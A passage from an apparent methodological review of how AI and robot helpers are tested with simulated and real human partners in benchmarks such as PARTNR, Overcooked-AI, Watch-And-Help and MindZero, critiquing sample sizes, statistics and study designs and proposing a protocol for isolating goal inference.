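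Li and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that reasoning models do better. They ran each model for ten hours and don't report how many tasks it attempted. Chang and colleagues' episodes took 36 minutes on average. At that rate, ten hours would fit about 17 episodes, which would give a success rate a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Li and colleagues may have run episodes faster or in parallel, but a lead of 4 points would need several hundred episodes to be convincing. The models are also old now, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones could do.

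The models' failures included trying to pick up objects in rooms they hadn't walked to, leaving one agent idle while the other worked, and declaring tasks finished too early.

### Who knows the goal

In PARTNR's published prompts for separate control, both agents receive the instruction, even though it reads like a request from the person to the robot. Each prompt also includes the information that the other agent is trying to solve the same task. The person's prompt gives it the role of "task giver" and the robot's gives it the role of "task receiver", but these roles matter only when an instruction contains words such as "I" or "you". The robot therefore knows as much about the goal as the person does, as in C-WAH.

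The simulated person has only the sentence and can misread it, as the robot can. The exact goal is in the checking program, which neither language model sees. In an assistance game, by contrast, the main agent knows the goal.

The instructions are often loosely worded, which makes the task easier for the robot. If an instruction mentions "the shelf" in a room with two, the checking program accepts either, so the robot can choose the closer one without inferring which was meant. A real speaker would probably mean one of them, and a helper might have to find out which.

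Chang and colleagues also tried to exclude instructions that can't be resolved without asking the speaker or knowing their preferences. Their example is a request to set the table for dinner that doesn't specify the table or the number of places, which they count as an error in task generation. This makes sense for automatic scoring, since a program can't check an unspecified preference, but it removes the tasks in which the robot would have to find out what the person wants.

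The agent is still uncertain about where the objects are, what its partner has done and what the partner will do next. Chang and colleagues suggest that inferring the partner's intent would make the pair faster, and the gap between central and separate control supports this. Intent here means which part of a shared task the partner is about to do, as in Overcooked-AI. PARTNR mainly tests planning and coordination, along with some language understanding.

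### Giving the instruction to the person only

Deleting the instruction from the robot's prompt would be the smallest change that hides the goal. The checking programs could stay the same. The existing robot, which reads the instruction, would be the known-goal control, and the single agent would be the baseline. For a random-goal control, the robot could receive a different instruction that fits the same house and objects.

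In the family room, the robot would see the person put the fire truck in the toy box and could guess that the toy food belongs there too. It would have no reason to think of the plants until the person moved one, and by then only one would be left. Other tasks have even less of a pattern. In one example from the published prompts, a spatula and a clamp go on a bedside table, and seeing the person put the spatula there would give the robot little reason to expect the clamp. As with social rearrangement, the test would need tasks with more of a pattern.

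A less drastic version would give the robot only part of the instruction. In a sample of 50 instructions, half began with a general aim, such as tidying the family room. The robot could be given just that aim and infer the details from what the person does.

The person's behaviour would also need to indicate the goal more reliably. If a fifth of the pair's actions serve no purpose, the robot will sometimes misjudge the goal from watching its partner. The scripted planner could play the person instead. It knows the exact goal and wastes less effort, but it may behave less like a real person.

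### Adding messages, partner information and preferences

Recent work on PARTNR has mostly changed what the agents know about the house and each other. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) examines which information about a partner is useful when a simulated person and a robot work on a shared task without exchanging messages. It directly addresses the coordination problem in the original results.

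*Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) lets the agents send messages and compares them with a pair that can't. The agents start in different rooms, and each keeps a private record of what it has seen. The paper describes the tasks as impossible for either agent alone, which is hard to reconcile with the original experiments, where a single agent succeeded 73% of the time. If one agent can do the whole task, dialogue is useful only when it saves more time than it takes.

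Agents also talk to each other in PARTNR-Dialog, a version of PARTNR used in *LLawCo* (2026). LLawCo gives language models written rules for cooperating, such as planning before acting and communicating clearly. In one episode with Qwen-3-14B, the robot explores first, and then the person gives it precise instructions. If only the person knew the task at the start, researchers could use the same message channel to test whether the robot asks when it is unsure.

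A request can also leave out a person's preferences. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization*, the study of memory mentioned earlier, includes requests that refer to "my cup" or "my movie night setup". The person knows what these mean, but the robot has to remember which cup is theirs or how they like the room arranged. In PARTNR, any cup of the right kind would count.

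## How helpers are tested with real people

In a human-in-the-loop evaluation, a real person controls the main agent. Researchers have run these tests in most of these environments, though often with few people. In the largest tests, the helper already knew the goal.

### Playing Overcooked-AI with strangers

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played all five kitchens with one of three agents: one trained by self-play, one trained with a population or one trained with a human model. The agent trained with a human model scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other agents in the remaining two. Its overall lead was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01).

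The first of those leads depends on which games count. In many games, people made no effort to cook. They watched the agent or got in its way, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that they were trying to find out where it would break, because they knew their partner was an AI. The researchers checked the games by hand and removed 41 of them, including some in which the person did nothing or the game ended early. When they kept these games in, the lead over the self-play agent just missed significance (p = 0.06). (For the overall comparison on the full data, the paper prints p < 0.01, but its F value of 4.10 corresponds to about 0.02.)

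Removing the games is reasonable if these people would have misbehaved with any partner, but it hides a fault in the agent if its awkward play made them give up. The three agents had similar numbers of games removed (11 for self-play and 15 for each of the others), so a large bias seems unlikely.

The analysis also appears to treat every game as independent, although the same 60 people played all of them. If two games by the same person have a correlation of 0.3 and about four games per person remain, the variance of the comparison is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times what the test assumes. The p-value for the overall difference between agents then rises from about 0.002 to about 0.04, which is still significant, but barely.

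Later Overcooked studies let each person play with several agents. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, 130 students played five pairs of games. Each pair had one game with COLE and one with another agent, in random order, and only the colour of the chef's hat distinguished the two agents. Students earned a bonus for reaching a target score in a kitchen, which gave them a reason to cook rather than experiment on the agent.

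*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) had 40 people play six rounds each, with a different agent every round. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* had 73 people play one episode with each of six agents, in one of two kitchens. Both studies trained several copies of each agent from different random starting points and drew one at random for each person, so the results didn't depend on a single lucky or unlucky training run.

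In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), participants practised alone, then played with four agents in random order. Eight participants also played with an expert human, to show what a good partner could achieve. They always played with the expert last, so part of the expert's advantage may reflect the participants' improvement with practice.

### Household tasks with a hidden goal

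For the original Watch-And-Help, Puig and colleagues ran two experiments on the same 30 tasks. In the first, six people worked alone, with two of them doing each task, and their average number of steps on each task became the baseline. These people were slightly faster than the simulated partner, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). In the second experiment, 12 other people completed 90 trials, each with one of three helpers: the planner with an inferred goal, the hybrid helper with an inferred goal, or the planner with a random goal. Each person did seven or eight trials and worked with each helper at least twice.

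After each trial, participants rated the helper from 1 to 7 on how much it knew about the goal, how helpful it was, and whether they would trust it to do its job. A 4 for helpfulness meant neutral, and a 1 meant the helper had made things worse. The ratings agreed with the measured performance, and the three helpers ranked in the same order as with the simulated partner.

Real and simulated partners differed significantly only when working with the random-goal helper. Pairs that included a real person completed more tasks, because people left the disputed object until last. This strategy works especially well under the simulation's rules because an episode ends in success as soon as every part of the goal is true. A person who puts the wine glass on the table last has therefore finished before the helper can take it away again. In a real home, the helper could still move the glass to the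 dishwasher afterwards.

In Online Watch-And-Help, Puig and colleagues recruited 10 people who had never used the system and ran 40 trials on 10 tasks. In each trial, the person worked alone or with one of three helpers: NOPA, the planner that follows the most likely goal, or the planner with a random goal. Participants didn't know which helper they had. The ranking again matched the one from simulation.

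Forty trials on 10 tasks with four conditions allow only one trial per combination of task and condition. The speedup for a task therefore compares one run with a helper to one run alone, and ordinary variation in people's speed affects both. This variation can produce an apparent speedup even when the helper has no effect. Suppose a person is equally likely to take 80 or 120 steps, with or without a helper. The four equally likely ratios are 1, 1, 80/120 and 120/80, which average 1.04, an apparent speedup of 4%.

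The most recent of these studies is the MindZero experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Twelve people from Johns Hopkins University completed four household tasks in the same environment. In one of the four settings, people worked alone. In the other three, they worked with a helper whose goals came from Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-4B trained with MindZero, or Gemini-3-Flash. Everything else about the helper stayed the same.

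| Source of the goals | Speedup, simulated partner | Speedup, real people | Standard error with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 2.3% | 2.6% | – |
| Qwen3-4B trained with MindZero | 19.1% | 19.7% | 6.3 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% | 23.4% | 6.4 points |

MindZero's standard error of 6.3 points, from 12 independent results, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 34%. People very probably finished faster with the helper, but the benefit could be anywhere from barely noticeable to saving a quarter of the steps. The untrained model's 2.6% is smaller than the 4% that variation alone produced in the example above.

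These three studies show that some helpers do better than others. None of them paired people with a helper that knew the true goal, so they don't show how much speed people lost because the helper had to infer it.

### Building the same house five times

In the Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues, each person built the same house five times, the first time for practice. In the other four, they built alone or with one of three partners: AssistanceZero, the imitation-trained helper or an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained helper and 4.0 for the expert.

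Laidlaw and colleagues describe AssistanceZero as nearly as helpful as the expert. By these averages, it closes about 60% of the gap between the imitation-trained helper and the expert, so "nearly" is a slight overstatement. The comparison with an expert is still useful, and most of the other studies lack one. If the expert couldn't see the blueprint either, the remaining gap between AssistanceZero and the expert shows how much better a person handles the same uncertainty, but not what a helper could do if it knew the design.

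### Robots in virtual reality and in shared homes

In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) let people wearing virtual reality headsets take the place of the simulated patient in Assistive Gym. They first had people test robots trained only in simulation to help with feeding, drinking, scratching and bathing. They then improved the simulated bodies used in training and trained revised versions of the robots. Eight participants tried both versions in a formal study. The original robots performed poorly, and the revised ones did significantly better. Participants disagreed that the original robots had succeeded in helping them and agreed that the revised ones had.

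The study gives strong evidence that success with a simulated person may not carry over to a real one, even when the robot's task is fully specified. It also shows that tests with people can help find and correct faults in the simulated partner. Because a virtual washcloth doesn't press on a real arm, people in virtual reality can judge where the robot moves and whether it reaches them, but not whether its touch is comfortable.

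Habitat 3.0 has a human-in-the-loop tool that lets a person control an avatar while a trained robot moves around the same home. Puig, Undersander and colleagues used it to run a study in which 30 people had to move two objects. Each person worked under three conditions: alone, with a robot trained with one learned partner, and with a robot trained with three planners. People finished in fewer steps with either robot than alone. Both robots had the objects' target locations, so the study measured how well they could share the work with a person.

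For PARTNR, Chang and colleagues collected trials from 129 people without special training. Some did the tasks alone, some in pairs, and some with a language model that controlled a robot. People completed about 93% of the tasks, whether alone or in pairs. A person working with the model took about 1.5 times as many steps as two people and 1.1 times as many as one person alone, so the model slowed people down.

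The trials with two people show that the tasks can be shared efficiently, so the model's failure to save time isn't simply due to tasks that suit only one person. Both partners read the instruction in every condition, so the gap between the model and a human partner reflects differences in planning and coordination rather than in inferring the goal.

### The designs side by side

The last column of the table shows whether the helper had to infer the goal.

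| Study | People | Who met which helper | What the study compared | Main measures | Hidden goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked-AI, Carroll and colleagues | 60 | One agent per person | Three training methods | Points | No |
| *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* | 130 | Two agents per person | COLE and one of four others | Points | No |
| *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* | 8 of them also with the expert | Four agents per person | Four agents and a human expert | Points, ratings | No |
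| *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* | 40 | Six agents per person | Six agents | Coordination, ratings | No |
| *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* | 73 | Six agents per person | Six training methods | Coordination, ratings | No |
| Watch-And-Help, Puig and colleagues | 6 alone, 12 with helpers | Three helpers per person | Alone, inferred goal (two helpers), random goal | Steps, success, ratings | Yes |
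| Online Watch-And-Help, Puig and colleagues | 10 | One helper or none in each trial | Alone, NOPA, likeliest goal, random goal | Steps | Yes |
| MindZero, Zhang and colleagues | 12 | One source of goals or none in each trial | Alone and three sources of goals | Steps | Yes |
| Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues | Five builds per person | Three partners per person | Alone, AssistanceZero, imitation, human expert | Actions, ratings | Yes |
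| Assistive VR Gym, Erickson, Gu and Kemp | 8 | Robots before and after revision | Original and revised training | Success, ratings | No |
| Habitat 3.0, Puig, Undersander and colleagues | 30 | Two robots per person | Alone and two training methods | Steps, collisions | No |
| PARTNR, Chang and colleagues | 129 | A human partner, a model or none | One person, two people, a person with a model | Steps, success | No |

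Evidence from real people is most limited for goal inference. The three household studies with hidden goals had 40 participants in total, including six who only worked alone. A single Overcooked study had more than three times as many. This may be partly because an Overcooked game runs in a web browser and takes a minute or two, while setting a table in a simulated apartment takes much longer.

### One helper per person or several

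In a between-subjects design, such as the first Overcooked study, each person meets one helper. Nobody can carry habits over from one helper to the next, but one helper may get more of the skilled players by chance. In a within-subjects design, each person meets several helpers, and researchers compare results from the same person. A slow player is slow with every helper, so their slowness cancels out.

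Having each person try both helpers can greatly reduce the number of people needed. If two results from the same person have a correlation of 0.7, 20 people who each try both helpers provide as precise a comparison as 134 people who each try only one, with 67 per helper. Pairing also made the comparison in the MindZero study more precise. If the results for MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash had come from different people, the difference between them would have had a standard error of about 9 points. Zhang and colleagues used a paired test, which gave p = 0.24 for a difference of 3.7 points. Assuming 12 pairs, that implies a standard error of about 3 points.

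The disadvantage is that people learn as they go. If someone building the same house takes 10% less time with each repeat, their fourth build after the practice round takes 73% as long as their first. If everyone built alone first and used the helper last, a helper that did nothing would appear to make people 37% faster. A practice round removes some of this effect, since people usually improve most at the beginning. Varying the order from person to person spreads the rest evenly across the helpers.

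Giving people a new task each time also stops them from memorising the solution, but some tasks are easier than others. Watch-And-Help avoids this problem by using the same 30 tasks for every helper. However, one group of people worked alone to provide its baseline and a different group worked with the helpers, so if the first group happened to be slow, every helper would look better than it was.

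Learning may change what people do without changing the score. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) followed people through repeated Overcooked episodes with the same kind of AI partner. The number of dishes the pair delivered stayed about the same, but people gradually delivered a larger share of them. Pairs of people improved over a similar series of episodes as they worked out a shared strategy. A study with one short episode per agent would miss both changes. Such a study measures how well an agent works with someone new, as in research on zero-shot coordination, but a household robot would work with the same people repeatedly.

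### What participants know

If people know which helper the researchers built, they may try harder with it or rate it more kindly. Keeping this from them is called blinding. In the COLE study, the agents wore different coloured hats, so participants could compare them without knowing which was new. Blinding is harder when one partner is a person, as in the Minecraft study, because participants might tell from a partner's movements that it is the expert.

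Participants can know that their helper is an AI without knowing which one they have. In the first Overcooked study, just knowing that their partner was an AI seems to have encouraged people to test it instead of working with it. Telling them they were playing with another person might have prevented this, but it would have been deceptive, and people who use a real assistant will know it is an AI.

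Another problem is that the researchers chose the participant's goal, both in the two household experiments by Puig and colleagues and in the Minecraft study. In Watch-And-Help, the participant saw the exact list of objects and places and was told to finish as fast as possible. The researchers therefore always knew the participant's goal and could give the same task to the simulated partner.

A goal assigned to a participant is unusually clear and stable. Someone setting their own table may not have decided between wine glasses and water glasses, or may settle for a plate on the coffee table, but a participant told to put two plates on the dinner table has to do exactly that. Participants also have no personal stake in the arrangement, so they may mind less when a helper spoils it. Tests with assigned goals therefore probably make inferring goals look easier, and wrong help less annoying,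 than they would be in someone's home.

### Menus, keys and time to think

In Watch-And-Help, participants clicked on an object and picked an action such as "open" from a menu, or moved with the arrow keys. They saw the same objects and had the same actions as the simulated partner. This makes the comparison fair and the controls simple, but it also makes people behave more like a planner. When someone selects "walk towards the fridge", the character goes straight there, without the hesitation or wandering of a person looking for something in a kitchen. Such movements are easy to interpret for a helper that has learned from a planner.

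Free control with a keyboard or headset restores more of that natural variation, but adds errors unrelated to the participant's goal. A participant who overshoots a doorway may seem to be heading for the next room. Assistive Gym needs free movement because the way a person holds out an arm is part of the task. A sensible compromise for testing goal inference would be to run some trials with each kind of control and check whether the helper's guesses get worse.

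Step counts leave out the time people spend thinking. Suppose someone takes 50 steps alone at two seconds per step, and 40 steps with a helper at three seconds per step, because they keep checking what it is doing. Measured in steps, the helper gives a 25% speedup, but the task takes 120 seconds instead of 100. Overcooked runs in real time, so slow decisions lower the score.

Laidlaw and colleagues measure a person's effort by counting the blocks that the person places or breaks, which leaves out the effort of watching the helper and noticing its mistakes. A study could measure this additional effort by asking people how demanding the task was, or by recording how often they undo something the helper did.

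### Ratings and performance

Ratings capture things that step counts miss, such as whether a helper was annoying. After each episode, participants in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* rated statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way", along with statements about whether the agent was frustrating, consistent and human-like. These ratings would help reveal an agent that scored well while making its partner do all the adapting. In the first Overcooked study, the agent trained with a human model let the person do most of the hard work from one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, which the score alone would not have shown.

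Watch-And-Help is the only one of these studies known to have asked people how much the helper knew about their goal. This comes closer to measuring goal inference than a general question about helpfulness, but people can judge a helper's knowledge only from what it does. They may underrate a helper that knows the goal but keeps dropping plates, or overrate one that brings the right plate by luck. Comparing the planner with the hybrid helper offers a check on this, because both get their goals from the same model. If their ratings for goal knowledge clearly differed, the difference would mostly reflect how well they carried out their plans.

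Ratings also depend on which helpers people can compare. AssistanceZero's rating of 3.1 is easier to interpret because the same people also rated an expert and a poor helper. In the IGLU building game, Mohanty and colleagues asked participants to choose the better of two builders, which avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently. But a forced choice can't show that both builders were bad, as they often were in that study.

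### Do simulated partners give the same results?

Researchers would like to test helpers on thousands of simulated episodes and use people only for a final check. Puig and colleagues argue that this is justified in Watch-And-Help because helping the simulated partner is generally comparable to helping real people. They used paired tests across the 30 tasks to compare average rewards with simulated and real partners. The difference was significant for the random-goal helper (p = 0.03), but not for the planner with inferred goals (p = 0.1) or the hybrid helper (p = 0.62). In Online Watch-And-Help, Puig and colleagues also found no significant difference for NOPA (p = 0.40).

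A non-significant difference means the data can't rule out a difference of zero. With few participants, they can't rule out a large difference either, so the test doesn't show that the two results are the same. For the Watch-And-Help planner, the observed difference was 1.78 times its standard error, and the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to more than twice the observed difference. If the tests all subtract in the same order, the results were better for real people with all three helpers.

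The NOPA comparison is weaker still because it had only 10 pairs of results. A test that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about as large as the standard deviation between pairs. The confidence interval extends to more than three and a half times the observed difference.

To show that two results are close enough to count as equivalent, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, for example 10 percentage points of speedup. They can then claim equivalence if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and +10 points. With 12 people and a standard error of 6.3 points, that interval extends about 11 points on either side of the estimate, so the study couldn't show equivalence even if the average results were identical.

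Matching rankings are somewhat better evidence. In both Watch-And-Help studies, three helpers ranked in the same order with people as in simulation, which would happen by chance one time in six. But one of the three had a random goal and would be expected to come last with any competent partner, so only the other two could have finished in either order. Habitat 3.0 concludes that automated tests can indicate how robots will rank with real people. But its human study compared only two robots, whose order would match by chance half the time. Their order in simulation also depended on the measure, since one robot completed more tasks and the other was slightly more efficient.

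In one case the order did change, with MindZero slightly ahead of Gemini-3-Flash in simulation and slightly behind with people. Neither gap is reliable. With 12 pairs, the interval for the difference with people runs from about 3 points in MindZero's favour to about 10 points in favour of Gemini-3-Flash. Zhang and colleagues call the two comparable, which fairly describes the averages, but the study could not establish that the two perform similarly. The large gap between the untrained and trained models appeared in both settings and is more convincing.

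Some results with real people clearly differ from those in simulation. The first Assistive Gym robots worked much less well with real people than their training suggested. In Overcooked-AI, training with a human model gave a smaller advantage with people than with the simulated proxy. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to people's ability to adapt to awkward agents. The people and the proxy also played with slightly different agents, because the researchers improved the agents' training after the user study and updated the simulated results without repeating the study.

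Tests with simulated partners have so far predicted large differences fairly well, such as whether a helper does better with an inferred goal than with a random one. They predict the exact size of a benefit poorly, and they overstate the harm done by a helper whose mistakes a person could work around. When two helpers are only a few points apart in simulation, their simulated ranking predicts which will do better with people little better than chance.

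### A protocol that would isolate goal inference

The missing study would give every participant the same helper but vary what it knows about the goal. Online Watch-And-Help would suit this study because its household goals are varied and the helper has to watch and help at the same time. The table lists five conditions, with invented results to show how to interpret them.

| Condition | What the helper knows about the goal | Average steps |
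|---|---|---|
| No helper | – | 100 |
| Wrong goal | A goal that conflicts with the person's | 115 |
| Fixed beliefs | How common each goal is, without learning from the person's actions | 90 |
| Goal inference | The same, plus what it learns from the person's actions | 75 |
| Known goal | The person's true goal | 65 |

In this example, goal inference saves 15 steps, reducing the total from 90 to 75. Knowing the goal from the start would save 10 more, so inference achieves 60% of the possible improvement over fixed beliefs. A study with only the first and fourth conditions would show a 33% speedup, and readers might credit all 25 saved steps to goal inference, although a helper that never learned from the person would have saved 10 of them. The wrong-goal condition shows how many steps a mistake adds.

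The comparison works only if the planner, speed, appearance and view of the apartment stay the same in all four conditions with a helper. The known-goal helper should receive the goal but not the person's next step, which gave the known-goal helper in the original Watch-And-Help an extra advantage. The procedure could then be as follows:

1. Before each episode, the computer draws a goal from a published distribution and shows it only to the participant. In a separate set of episodes, participants choose their own goal from a list and record it before they start. The helper's starting beliefs for these episodes come from the choices of earlier participants.
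2. Each participant practises alone, then does one task in each condition. The tasks rotate across conditions, so that no helper gets the easy ones. With five conditions, ten different orders are enough for every condition to appear equally often in each position and to follow every other condition equally often.
3. Neither the participant nor the person giving instructions knows which helper is active. The rules for excluding a game are fixed in advance, and the results appear with and without the excluded games.
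4. The software records steps, time, the participant's own actions and how often they undo the helper's work. It also saves the helper's probability for the true goal at every step, to show whether a slow episode came from late inference or poor planning.
5. After each episode, participants rate how well the helper understood their goal, how useful it was and how much attention it needed.

The main comparison should be between goal inference and fixed beliefs, with one result per person. Averaging the logarithm of the number of steps would prevent natural variation from producing a false speedup, because a run of 80 steps against 120 and a run of 120 against 80 would cancel out.

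The MindZero figures give a rough idea of how many people a study needs. A standard error of 6.3 points with 12 people implies a standard deviation of about 22 points between people. If the difference between two helpers varies as much from person to person, a study needs about 40 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. Recruiting 50 would allow five for each of the ten orders and leave room for exclusions.

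The same helpers should also complete the same episodes many times with the simulated partner. Showing that results with the simulated partner are within 10 points of those with people would take slightly more than 40 participants, if the true difference is zero. The comparison should cover both the total number of steps and the benefit of goal inference, because a simulated partner can be as fast as a person and still reveal its goal much sooner.
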